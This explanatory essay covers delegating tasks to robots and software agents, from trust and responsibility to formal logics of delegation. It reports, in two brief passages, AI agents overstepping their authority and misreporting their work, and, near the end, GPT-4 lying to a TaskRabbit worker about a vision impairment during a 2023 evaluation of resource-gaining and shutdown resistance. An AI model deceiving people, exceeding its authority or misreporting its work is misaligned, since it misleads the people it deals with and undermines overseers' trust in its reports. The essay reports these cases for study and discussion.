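# Delegating tasks to artificial agents: what it means and what it asks of the person who delegates

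## What handing a task to a machine involves

Delegating a task means giving it to someone else to do on one's behalf, with some discretion about how. Managers delegate to their staff, clients to lawyers, and parents to babysitters. People now also speak of delegating the vacuuming to a robot or a month's correspondence to software. There is disagreement about whether the word means the same thing in both cases. The disagreement matters in practice because delegation between people creates duties, and somebody has to carry those duties when one of the parties is a machine.

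Suppose that the owner of a restaurant, about to leave for a month, asks her head chef to hire a new kitchen hand. The task is to fill the post; she is the delegator and he is the delegate. He has discretion, since she has named neither a candidate nor a place to advertise, though she may well have set a wage that he must not exceed. Once he agrees, he owes her the hiring. If the post is still empty when she comes back, she can hold that against him, where before his agreement she could only have wished that he would do it. He also owes her a report: whom he took on, at what wage, what went wrong along the way. His acceptance of the task creates both duties. (An employment contract often works as acceptance in advance for whole classes of task, which is why the chef may not be free to refuse.)

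A restaurant owner who delegates hiring to her chef takes on new duties. She has to choose someone who can do the job, tell him what he needs to know, give him the means to do it, and be available to answer questions. She also keeps some responsibility for the hiring itself. If diners wait an hour for their food because the kitchen is short-staffed, she can't excuse the delay by saying that hiring was the chef's job.

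Many things that resemble delegation lack one of these elements. The chef does not delegate to his knife when he chops onions, because the knife decides nothing about how they are chopped. If the owner had left a note telling him to ring a particular candidate at nine and offer her the job at a particular wage, he would have had an order to carry out and almost nothing to decide. If the owner had gone away without asking anyone to hire, or had told the chef to deal with everything and never enquired again, she would have abandoned the task. A delegator can still ask about the work, correct it and take it back. These boundaries are blurred because discretion comes in degrees, and even the chef with the note chooses his tone of voice on the telephone.

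Delegation to software has the same boundaries. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) places it between subroutines, which are small fixed pieces of code that a larger program calls when needed, and fully autonomous agents, which can pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permissions. Under the paper's definition, delegation passes on authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, so merely splitting a job into pieces does not count. Giving a machine authority is easy, since a password is often enough. It is much less clear that responsibility can be transferred to a machine in the same way.

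Artificial agents are robots or software systems that act towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. The word "agent" causes some confusion because economists and lawyers use it for any delegate, human or not, and call the delegator the principal.

### A lifting robot and a train ticket

Consider the manager of a care home where several residents cannot get out of a chair unaided. She assigns a lifting robot to help them stand on the morning round. The robot moves up to the chair, places its padded arms, takes part of the resident's weight, and adjusts its speed and support as the resident rises. She has handed over the physical work, together with a band of small choices inside each lift: when to begin, how fast to go, how much weight to take, when to stop and lower the resident again. (The robot's designers had already divided the work between human and machine in general, which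 is a different act from her decision to use it for these residents on this morning.)

She still decides which residents the robot may lift and whether a care worker stands by. She can take the machine out of service, and she answers to families and inspectors. The home has also committed to looking after its residents properly, and assigning a robot does not release it from that commitment.

In the other case, a man types "get me to Leeds on Friday morning, not too expensive" to a software agent that has access to his rail account and bank card. He has handed over the choice of train, fare and seat, the power to spend his money, and the interpretation of his request, including whether 11.40 is still morning and what counts as expensive. He keeps the purpose of the journey and the power to withdraw the card. He also bears the consequences, such as missing his meeting if the train arrives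 too late.

The cases differ in whose interests are at stake and in what the agent must use its discretion for. The traveller delegates an affair of his own and bears most of the loss if it goes badly. The manager delegates care that she owes to other people, and the resident in the robot's arms is neither delegator nor delegate and may never have had a say. "Help the residents stand" is a fairly clear instruction, but the movements are difficult, so the robot needs discretion in how it carries them out. Buying a ticket takes only a few clicks, but the agent has to judge what the traveller meant, which is hard to know.

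Both tasks contain a step that is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues include reversibility among the properties that should determine how closely a delegator controls a task, and contrast drafting an email with sending one. Paying for a non-refundable ticket is hard to reverse, like sending an email, while searching a timetable is not. A fall during a lift is far worse than a mistaken email or purchase.

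### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. People rely on bridges, alarm clocks, and the habits of neighbours who don't know anyone is counting on them. Someone whose alarm clock fails will be annoyed, but it would be odd for him to feel betrayed. A person who trusts in the demanding sense also holds that the other party is obliged to do what is expected, so a failure can be a betrayal as well as a disappointment. The restaurant owner trusts her chef in this sense. If she had put a camera in the office and counted on his fear of dismissal, she would have been relying on him but hardly trusting him.

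Engineers tend to use "trust" both for expecting something to work and for the kind of trust that can be betrayed. When Tomašev and colleagues write of calibrating trust, they mean matching confidence in a delegate to what the delegate can do, which is also possible with a ladder. Using one word for both is harmless until an argument shifts from one sense to the other. If a survey finds that care workers trust a lifting robot, this probably means that they expect it not to drop anyone. It gives no reason to think that the robot could betray their trust in the way a colleague could.

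The manager and the resident both rely on the robot, though the resident perhaps does so only for lack of an alternative. Whether either of them can trust it depends on whether it can have obligations to them. The chef took on an obligation by agreeing to do the hiring, whereas the robot was only switched on. The ticket agent is a harder case because it may well reply, "Sure, I'll book that for you", which sounds like an acceptance. Much of the disagreement over delegation to machines is about whether such a reply can actually be one.

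### Three kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "trust". Task responsibility is the duty to see that a task gets done. Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for what happened. On the usual view, it requires that the person had some control over the outcome and knew, or could have known, what they were doing. Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay or punish them. This can happen even if they did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to compensate a customer for an employee's negligence.

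Suppose the robot lowers a resident too quickly and she breaks her wrist. Getting residents up safely is still the manager's task, as it was before the robot arrived, and a care worker told to stand by shares it. But the manager is not necessarily to blame for the injury. If she had ignored a warning about the machine, she is clearly open to blame. If she had read the safety records and trained her staff, and the cause was a faulty sensor that nobody could have suspected, she may not be to blame, and perhaps nobody is. Philosophers who think such cases are real call them responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which no human meets the conditions of moral responsibility. The home or the manufacturer may still have to pay compensation, depending on the country's law.

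The ticket is a milder case. If the agent books the wrong Friday, the traveller still has to get himself to Leeds. Hardly anyone would blame him for more than carelessness. Who pays for the useless ticket depends on contract and consumer law, and neither his task nor his carelessness settles it. So the claim, often made by companies and regulators, that "the human remains responsible" can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

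### From fixed automation to loosely worded instructions

For most of the history of automation, people had little reason to describe using a machine as delegation. A thermostat or a station ticket machine follows steps set by its designer, and the user chooses among the available settings. Expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's rules, came closer to delegation. Tomašev and colleagues describe the early ones as a first attempt to delegate routine decisions to software.

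In the 1990s researchers began to write about software agents, programs meant to act for a user by sorting mail or arranging meetings, and described them in terms borrowed from office work. Milewski and Lewis published *Delegating to Software Agents* in 1997, and *Theory of Mind and Delegation to Robotic Virtual Agents* (Sun, Botev and colleagues, 2022) still referred to it twenty-five years later. But the older agents had a fixed set of actions and followed predefined steps. A ticket program might have searched a timetable by date and price, but the user would have had to enter a price because the program could not interpret "not too expensive".

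Agents built on large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text, accept instructions of that kind. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that this changes what the user hands over. An instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to interpret the request, plan the work, choose the actions and decide what to report back. The user therefore gives the agent discretion as well as the authority to act, even without thinking about it. Delegation is also becoming more common. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. Robots have changed in the same direction, but less far. Tomašev and colleagues report only that language models have "shown promise" in letting people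 specify a robot's goals more interactively.

Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and looked for cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They left out cases in which the agent was simply not capable of the job. A language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, found such failures in 4,367 posts. Agents had overstepped their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without getting anywhere. The posts cannot be used to estimate how common these failures are, since people post when something has annoyed them. But an employer might make much the same complaints about a person, which suggests that users bring the expectations of ordinary delegation to the machine. This does not show that the machine owes them anything.

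The best-known measure of how large a task an agent can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one in two. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, and the press then reported a horizon of about one human working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes that figure from The Information, a technology news outlet, so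 it is third-hand here.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it does not measure how long an agent can work on its own. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. An agent with a one-in-two success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A delegator benefits greatly from being able to tell which group a task belongs to.

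METR (2026) also denies, in a January note by one of the method's main authors, that a horizon of a given number of hours means people can delegate shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and no care-home manager would accept a lifting robot with a one-in-two chance of success. Horizons also vary widely by type of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen, and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The travel agent that has to find its way around a booking site is closer to the screen tasks than to METR's software suite, and the lifting robot is closer to making coffee.

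Agents do less well in actual work than the headline time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI was measuring its own product on a kind of work that suits it, so the figure doesn't show how well agents would do in care homes or on railways. Still, the rate doubled in seven months, which explains why people now hand over tasks they would have kept in the spring.

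### Five accounts of the relation

There are five accounts of what happened when the manager assigned the robot and the traveller sent his request. The first treats delegation as a relation between two agents, human or artificial, in which the delegator builds the other's action into her own plan. A more sceptical account holds that machines cannot have obligations to anyone, so people rely on them as they rely on a bridge and entrust tasks only to one another. The third, by contrast, treats a robot that works alongside people as a partner, with duties towards them and perhaps claims on them. The fourth focuses on the delegating human and holds that she stays responsible for what the machine does, because the machine cannot take over that responsibility. The fifth treats delegation as a grant of limited authority, so the questions are what the delegate may do, with which resources, and who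 can withdraw the permission.

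## Delegation as a relation between two agents

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, developed a theory that describes people, robots and software in the same terms. They saw a need for one because computer scientists often define an agent as something that acts on behalf of someone, and it is hard to say what "on behalf of" means without an account of delegation.

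In Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), A delegates to B when A wants something that B does and includes it in her own plan. The care-home manager has a plan for the morning, and the robot's lifts are steps in it. A task is a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the result it brings about. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action, though she may not know which. The traveller who wants to be in Leeds on Friday has delegated a series of clicks on a booking site, which he will never see being made.

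The theory describes both parties by their beliefs (what they take to be true), their goals (what they want to be true) and their intentions (what they are set on doing). Computer scientists call this the BDI model, for belief, desire and intention, and have written programs that store these states explicitly. In this model, a robot with the right states can delegate a task or take one on.

### Weak, mild and strict delegation

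In weak delegation, the delegator exploits what the delegate was going to do anyway. Suppose a physiotherapist at the care home needs a resident on her feet at nine for walking practice. The physiotherapist knows that the lifting robot gets this resident up every morning at about 8:50, so she books the session for nine without telling anyone.

For the physiotherapist to delegate to the robot, six things must be true of her. Her goal is for the resident to be standing by nine. She believes that the robot can bring this about and that it will do so in time. She prefers to reach her goal through the robot. She has also made it a goal that the robot does it, and another that she does not do the lifting herself. If the delegate were a care worker, she would also have to believe that he intended to do it.

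All of these conditions concern the delegator. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore accept that weak delegation can exist in the delegator's mind alone, and that the delegate need not have a mind. The lifting robot qualifies, and a neighbour whose habits someone has quietly come to count on seems to qualify too. Weak delegation looks very much like what most people would call reliance. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the delegator's goal, beliefs and preference together as her trust in the robot, though none of these could be betrayed. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi acknowledges that the basic notion is broader than the one organisations use, where the delegator also empowers the delegate and passes on resources and some duty. Tomašev and colleagues use a definition of the organisational kind. Because weak delegation doesn't require the delegate to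 have a duty, someone who denies that machines can have duties can still accept everything the theory says about it.

In mild delegation, the next level up, the delegator brings about the delegate's action but still doesn't ask for it. If the robot starts a lift whenever a resident leans forward, the physiotherapist can tell the resident to lean forward. She has then caused the robot to act and built its action into her plan without any agreement from the robot.

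Strict delegation needs an agreement. The delegate (B) knows that the delegator (A) is relying on it and takes on the task. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call adoption, B acquires a goal because A has it and keeps the goal for as long as A does. After the agreement, both believe that A has the goal, that B is able to reach it, and that A is leaving it to B. They also believe that B intends to reach it for A and is socially committed to A to do so. Each knows that the other holds these beliefs. The restaurant owner and her chef meet all these conditions once he has agreed.

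The lifting robot could conceivably come close to this. The manager sends the morning list, and the robot's software compares it with the robot's battery charge and weight limit. It returns "accepted" for eleven residents and "declined" for a twelfth who is too heavy. The program now represents the manager's goal and the robot's ability, and it contains a schedule that will drive the robot's movements. It is much harder to say what in the program could count as the social commitment.

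### How much the delegator leaves open

Delegations also differ in how fully the delegator specifies the task. In closed delegation she specifies all of it, and the delegate only executes. An instruction to raise the padded arms by forty centimetres over eight seconds, starting at 8.15, would be closed. In open delegation she names a result, or an action so abstract that the delegate has to work out the details, such as "help the residents stand". Falcone and Castelfranchi also count an instruction as open if it leaves the delegate to judge whether to act at all, such as "lift her if she is up to it".

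In explaining why people delegate openly, Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on ignorance of circumstances than on lack of time or know-how. The manager at her desk can't know how a resident slept or where someone has left a footstool, so a workable plan has to leave some decisions to whoever is on the spot. They even claim that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, because the agent at least has to monitor and adapt its own movements. That seems right for the robot, whose forty centimetres will depend on how the resident shifts her weight.

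Someone who delegates a task openly also delegates some of the thinking: finding a plan, choosing among alternatives, and deciding when a step is finished. If the delegate passes parts of the plan to others in the same way, the result may be a plan that nobody knows in full, though someone knows each part. Open delegation has another drawback, which is that the better an agent is at solving problems, the more likely it is to come back with something other than what the delegator had in mind.

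In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman make a related distinction between design, where a designer divides the labour in advance, and delegation, where a supervisor divides it during operation. By that test, the care-home manager delegates when she gives the robot the east corridor this morning and keeps one frail resident for a care worker. In their Playbook interface, which is modelled on team sports, the supervisor calls a play that both sides already understand in outline, then adds as much detail as the situation requires. The same person can thus move between nearly closed and very open delegation during a shift.

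The delegator has to decide who will check the work as well as who will do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi give her four options. The robot can verify from its own sensors that the resident is standing, a care worker can look in, the manager can check in person, or nobody checks. The last may happen without anyone choosing it, because people often don't discuss who will check. On this account, a delegate has more autonomy when the task is less specified, when the delegator gives up the checking or hands it to the delegate, and when the delegate is given more of the decisions. A manager can therefore give the robot wide discretion over speed and none over whom to lift. Falcone and Castelfranchi think she should do this if she has good evidence of its balance but little evidence of its judgement.

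Sub-delegation complicates this. Suppose the lifting robot sends a second robot to fetch a walking frame. The manager then relies on a machine she did not choose and may not know about. In *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics* (2011), Doherty, Heintz and Landén let the delegator forbid sub-delegation as one of the constraints on the task.

### Less, more or other than the delegator asked

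A delegate can also take on a different task from the one it was given. Falcone and Castelfranchi think that a good delegate will sometimes do this deliberately, because the delegator has asked for something impossible, useless or harmful to her other aims. They sort these departures into levels of help, and *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) lists all seven. In the table, the manager has told the robot to lift a resident out of her chair with its padded arms and leave her standing.

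| Level of help | What the delegate does | The lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Exactly the task | Lifts her and leaves her standing |
| Sub help | Only part of the result | Brings her to the edge of the seat and stops |
| Over help | The task and more | Lifts her, then steadies her as far as the breakfast table |
| Critical help | The result by another plan | Guides her to a rail, where she pulls herself up |
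| Critical sub help | Part of the result by another plan | Has her use the rail, but only to reach the edge of the seat |
| Critical over help | More than the result, by another plan | Has her use the rail, then steadies her as far as the table |
| Hyper-critical help | Neither the action nor the result, but something else in the delegator's interest | Leaves her seated because she looks faint, and calls a nurse |

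Most people would want the robot to be capable of hyper-critical help, and would be alarmed if it gave it often.

The interesting conflicts arise when the delegate means well and nobody has misunderstood anything. A delegate that departs from its instructions can upset the rest of a plan it can't see. For example, a ticket agent might choose a cheaper train that leaves an hour earlier, before the traveller's lift can get him to the station. The delegator may also believe that the delegate is wrong about what its action will achieve. Or the delegator may object that the delegate had no standing to make the change, even if it was a good one. Falcone and Castelfranchi explain standing in terms of entitlement. A delegate is entitled to do something when both sides know that the delegator is committed to not opposing it or being astonished by it. Software engineers now try to record such permissions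 in authorisation schemes, which raise problems of their own. Falcone and Castelfranchi's later paper, *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), describes both sides adjusting the delegate's autonomy as the work goes on, for instance when the delegate's confidence in itself or in the circumstances rises or falls.

Cantucci and colleagues tested how people respond to a delegate that departs from its instructions. Each of 84 participants told a robot which artistic periods they liked, how much detail they wanted and how much crowding they would tolerate. The robot then offered two tours of a virtual museum in random order, one giving literal help and the other critical help, in which it altered the plan. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the quality of the critical tour higher, at 3.52 against 3.17. But when they judged how well the robot's choices matched their stated tastes,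 they rated the literal tour higher, at 3.82 against 3.48. Each gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so neither is large. Still, the pattern fits the theory that people can enjoy the result of critical help and hold the departure against the helper. A slightly disappointing virtual tour also does a participant very little harm, so the experiment is a poor guide to what residents would accept from a lifting robot.

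### Responsibility in Norman and Reed's logic

Falcone and Castelfranchi describe what the two parties believe and intend. They say less about who is responsible afterwards. The formal system in Norman and Reed's *A Logic of Delegation* (2009) centres on this responsibility and has two basic operators. S(x, A) means that agent x is responsible for achieving state of affairs A, and T(x, α) means that x is responsible for carrying out action α. Neither requires x to act in person, since x may tell someone else to do it.

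Delegation appears when one operator sits inside another. Let m be the manager, r the robot and α the lift. Then S(m, T(r, α)) says that the manager is responsible for the robot's being responsible for the lift. Two things follow in the logic:

- S(m, T(r, α)) → T(r, α): the robot is indeed responsible for the lift.
- S(m, T(r, α)) → T(m, α): the manager is responsible for it as well.

The second implication is an axiom that Norman and Reed take from the logician Brian Chellas, who took it from an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. So although they speak of transferring responsibility, the delegate becomes responsible while the delegator remains as responsible as before.

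The axiom is controversial. In the rival logic of Belnap and Perloff, every combination of the agents' choices is possible, so nothing x chooses can settle what y chooses. This means x can never be responsible, in the relevant sense, for y's being responsible for something, unless x and y are the same agent. For machines, this has the odd consequence that the more a delegate really makes its own choices, the harder it is to say that the delegator acted through it. A robot with no choices would fit the maxim best, but we would hardly need a theory of delegation to describe it.

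Norman and Reed also weaken the conclusion when the action lies in the future. If x is responsible for it being the case that y will be responsible for α, then x is responsible for it being the case that α will happen: S(x, F T(y, α)) → S(x, F α), where F means "at some point in a possible future". This makes the manager answerable for the lift taking place, which is close to her task responsibility, without treating her as having lifted anyone.

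The word "responsible" has an unusual meaning here. The axiom S(x, A) → A means that an agent is responsible for achieving something only if it actually comes about. Without F, the operator describes authorship more than duty, so a chef who never fills the post was never responsible, in that sense, for filling it. With F, the formula requires only that the post gets filled in some possible future, so he can still fail. Another axiom rules out responsibility for contradictory results, so a delegate told to fill the post and to leave it empty cannot be responsible for both, even if he says he has agreed to both.

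A delegate acquires its responsibility through an imperative, such as an order or a request, and discharges it by satisfying the imperative in the right way. In an earlier paper, *Delegation and responsibility*, Norman and Reed distinguish whole-hearted satisfaction from merely extensional satisfaction, which roughly means that the ordered result comes about, no matter how. If a care worker helps the resident up before the robot arrives, the resident is standing, as the manager wanted. But the robot has not carried out its task, and a record crediting it with the lift would be wrong.

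### Delegation as a speech act on unmanned aircraft

If delegation works through orders and requests, it is what philosophers call a speech act, something people do by speaking, like promising or apologising. Each speech act has conditions it must meet to succeed. For example, a speaker cannot promise what she knows she cannot do. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats the mental components of delegation as conditions of this kind. Doherty and colleagues, who build small unmanned aircraft and helicopters at Linköping University in Sweden, also tied the conditions to working software.

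They call the speech act S-Delegate(A, B, τ). A is the delegator, B the delegate, and the task τ consists of a plan α, a goal φ and a set of constraints such as time limits. Bel(A, …) means that A believes what follows. The preconditions have to hold beforehand:

| Precondition | In words |
|---|---|
| Goal(A, φ) | φ is a goal of the delegator |
| Bel(A, Can(B, τ)) | The delegator believes that the delegate can do the task |
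| Bel(A, Dependent(A, B, τ)) | The delegator believes that she depends on the delegate for it |
| Bel(B, Can(B, τ)) | The delegate believes that it can do the task |

The postconditions hold once the act has succeeded:

| Postcondition | In words |
|---|---|
| Goal(B, φ) and Bel(B, Goal(B, φ)) | The delegate has the goal and is aware of having it |
| Committed(B, α) | The delegate is committed to the plan |
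| Bel(B, Goal(A, φ)) | The delegate believes that the delegator has the goal |
| Can(B, τ) | The delegate really can do the task, and so also intends to |
| Intend(A, do(B, α)) | The delegator intends that the delegate carry out the plan |
| MutualBel(A, B, all the above and SociallyCommitted(B, A, τ)) | Both believe all this, and that the delegate has a commitment to the delegator |

This version is for closed delegation. In open delegation, the delegate may substitute another plan, α′, if it believes α′ will reach the goal and the delegator agrees. Either the delegator or the delegate can be human. For example, an aircraft may delegate to its operator in the same form as the operator delegates to it.

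Taken literally, these conditions imply that a task can't be delegated to someone incapable of it, because success entails Can(B, τ). This is strange, since a restaurant owner who leaves the hiring to a chef who is incapable of it has still delegated, though badly. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) uses degrees of ability instead. An agent has the power to do a task only if its probability of success is above a high threshold. Between that threshold and a lower one, nobody can say whether it has the power, and a task at METR's 50% time horizon might well fall there. The paper also distinguishes depending on a delegate from believing that one does, so a delegator may rely on an agent that can't do the job even though she could do it herself.

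In the Linköping system, "B can do τ" means, for a simple action, that the aircraft has the capability (a camera, say, or equipment for carrying a load) and the resources (fuel, battery), and that the constraints are consistent. For example, a flight's end time is its start time plus distance divided by speed, and the speed must lie between the aircraft's minimum and maximum. If the resulting end time breaks a deadline further up the plan, the aircraft cannot do the task. For each part of a complex task, the aircraft must be able to do the part itself or find another agent it can delegate the part to, and the same test then applies to that agent.

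In *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework* (2011), Doherty and Heintz work through the example of a rescue mission. An operator has found five survivors and wants to get a box of supplies to each. She has two aircraft, P1 and P2, and may borrow a colleague's idle aircraft, P3. P1 and P2 can each carry one box, but only P1 can lift a carrier that holds four. The plan is to fly the loaded carrier to a point near four of the survivors and deliver their boxes from there, while somebody takes a single box to the distant fifth survivor.

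The operator delegates the whole mission to P1, which then sub-delegates by auction. For each step, the candidate aircraft bid how much extra effort it would take to add that step to their existing tasks, and the lowest bid wins. P1 is nearest the depot and wins the first two boxes to be loaded. By then its planned position has changed, and P2 wins the other two. P1 takes the carrier, since no other aircraft can, and also the four deliveries at the far end, since it will already be there. P2 gets the distant survivor.

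The plan takes 58 minutes, much longer than the operator expected, so she adds a limit of 30 minutes. No aircraft, not even P3, can now reach the distant survivor within the constraints. P1 therefore goes back through its earlier allocations to find the one that makes the constraints inconsistent. Undoing the final deliveries does not help, nor does undoing the carrier flight, but undoing the loading makes the constraints consistent again. P1 then resumes the auctions from the last box. When it finds an allocation that works, it reports to the operator, who inspects the plan and approves it. Her approval confirms the delegation and starts the mission.

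The plan she hands over fixes the steps and their order, and leaves open only which aircraft takes each step and when. Even so, no aircraft leaves until she has seen how P1 proposes to allocate the work. She also changes the division of labour during operation, which counts as delegation under Miller and Parasuraman's distinction. The case study's performance tests count the messages that the aircraft exchange while allocating tasks, and establishing that no allocation could meet a deadline took many messages. The tests do not measure how well operators judged the plans they were shown.

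### Whether built-in states are enough

An obvious objection is that the engineers chose the words. They wrote a routine that compares fuel with distance and called its output a belief, but they could have called it "check 4" without changing any flight. If so, the formalism would show only that the software does what its builders wanted, described in flattering terms.

The objection is weaker for beliefs than it looks. Doherty and Heintz point out that an aircraft can only believe that it can do a task, because the task lies in the future and something may prevent it. This belief state represents something, can be false, and determines which aircraft gets the job. That is much of what beliefs do in people. Engineers put the state there, but a state's origin doesn't obviously determine what kind of state it is. The restaurant owner can't observe her chef's mind directly either, and she too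 attributes an intention to him based on what he says and does.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) say that a society can include both people and artificial agents if the artificial agents have something like a theory of mind, the ability to form beliefs about what others believe and want. They define an agent by its repertoire of actions, its mental attitudes and the architecture that connects them, and apply this definition to people and machines alike. The lifting robot would need some representation of the manager's aims, and a thermostat could never be more than a weak or mild delegate. The condition is demanding, but engineering could meet it. It is easier to verify in a BDI program, which stores its goals where an engineer can read them, than in the traveller's ticket agent. That agent's language model contains no list of goals, so the traveller has to infer its "intention" to book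 from its behaviour.

The conditional answer works less well for commitment than for belief. Doherty and colleagues specify Can(B, τ) in detail, including fuel and flying time, but they don't specify SociallyCommitted(B, A, τ) in comparable detail. They remark that a commitment typically creates obligations, then discuss how much freedom the delegate has in choosing its plan. In the allocation process, the nearest thing to a commitment is an entry assigning a step to an aircraft, together with the constraints that the step adds to the aircraft's schedule. The entry binds the aircraft in one way, because anything the aircraft takes on later must be consistent with it.

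An obligation between people also has consequences when it is broken. If the chef fails to hire anyone, he owes the owner an explanation and perhaps an apology, and she is entitled to resent the failure. When P2 fails to reach the fifth survivor, the operator learns that a belief about its abilities was false, and she can reassign the step. The preconditions and postconditions don't specify what P2 would owe her, or what it would mean for P2 to owe anything. Engineers could usefully add a rule that makes a failing aircraft send an explanation, but sceptics who deny that a program can accept a task would say that the rule only adds another message.

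## The view that machines are relied on, not entrusted

An aircraft that fails to deliver a box of supplies has not let its operator down in the way a colleague could. Sceptics about delegation to machines build on this difference, arguing that the aircraft never owed its operator the delivery. They can still grant that it stores something an engineer may call a goal, and even that it plans better than she does. On their view, saying that she delegated the flight to it is a figure of speech, like saying that a car refuses to start in the cold.

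*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) introduces the usual view among philosophers, that trust requires more than reliance, with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Someone who carelessly breaks a precious vase owes its owner an apology, but a shelf that collapses under the vase does not.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument that sceptics draw from this. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations towards the person relying on it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. Nor can they be untrustworthy, because the concept does not apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy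 AI, called the guidelines' guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues disagree, and would keep applying the word "trustworthy" to machines, but as a separate notion from trust between people.

### Trust that passes through the machine

Fossa (2019), in *«I Don't trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, applies the distinction to delegation. He begins by observing that what people mostly do with artificial agents is allocate tasks to them. Whether the relation is one of trust therefore depends on what allocating a task involves. Between people it usually involves trust. Donati quotes Fossa's explanation of why it may seem to involve trust with artificial agents too, which is that they take an active part in the social organisation of work, as humans do. The lifting robot, for example, fills a care worker's place on the morning rota. A manager who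 would never give that place to someone she distrusted may well feel that she has to trust the robot.

Fossa thinks "reliance" describes her direct relation to the robot more accurately. She expects the lifts to go well, presumably because they have gone well before or she has read the safety records. But Fossa also describes artificial agents as mediums of human action. Anyone who relies on the robot depends on the people who designed it, made it, sold it and put it into service. Those people can be careless or lie about a safety test, so she can trust them in the demanding sense. On Fossa's account, the robot mediates this trust but is not its object.

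The indirect part of the argument helps explain why the manager should feel let down, and not merely unlucky, on learning that the manufacturer had hidden a fault. Her reaction would be hard to explain if her relation to the robot were only reliance. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental role, and not of the artefact alone.

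People readily talk of trusting machines and delegating to them because the vocabulary of tools now sounds inadequate, as Fossa argues in *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*. A self-driving car doesn't seem to be a tool in the way a hammer is, so speakers borrow words from living things. The borrowing has some basis in engineering, because designers build these machines to reproduce functions that only organisms used to perform. Norbert Wiener, whom Fossa quotes, called such a machine an "operative image" because it can do what the original does without looking like it.

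The borrowed words also carry expectations that only partly fit machines. "Delegate", for example, suggests that somebody has accepted the task. Fossa doesn't want to dictate usage, only to make people aware of these expectations, and he himself writes of tasks "delegated" to machines. His argument is about trust, so the claim that we delegate to machines only in a figurative sense needs a further premise about accepting a task.

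### Starting a program and asking a person

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person presses a button to start each production cycle. The robots then do everything else, and they cannot stop until they have built the car or failed to. In one cycle a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute out of other parts. The finished car works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they were executing a program that had provided for adaptation from the beginning.

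The example represents a real episode from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could gain resources and resist being shut down. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and got help from a worker on the odd-job platform TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The experimenters had nudged the model with suggestions, but Calderonio stresses that none was a direct command. He says that if the lie was the machine's action, we should hold the machine responsible for it, and if it wasn't, we need some other description of what happened.

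One available description is that a human had delegated a goal and the system was pursuing it. Calderonio rejects this, and his reasoning can be put in five steps:

1. A person who delegates hands over a particular function and expects the receiver to accept or acknowledge it.
2. A receiver can accept a task only if it could have opposed the request.
3. A program cannot oppose its own activation.
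4. A program therefore accepts nothing, and the person who starts it performs a one-sided act.
5. Between people, responsibility for carrying out the task passes to the delegate along with the power to do it. Where nobody has accepted, no responsibility passes.

Calderonio grants that someone can transfer powers to a program, as the traveller does when he gives his ticket agent the use of a bank card. But the traveller cannot get the agent to commit to the booking, and whatever it does next, however inventive, carries out what he started. If this is right, strict delegation to a machine is impossible, because the delegate must commit to the task.

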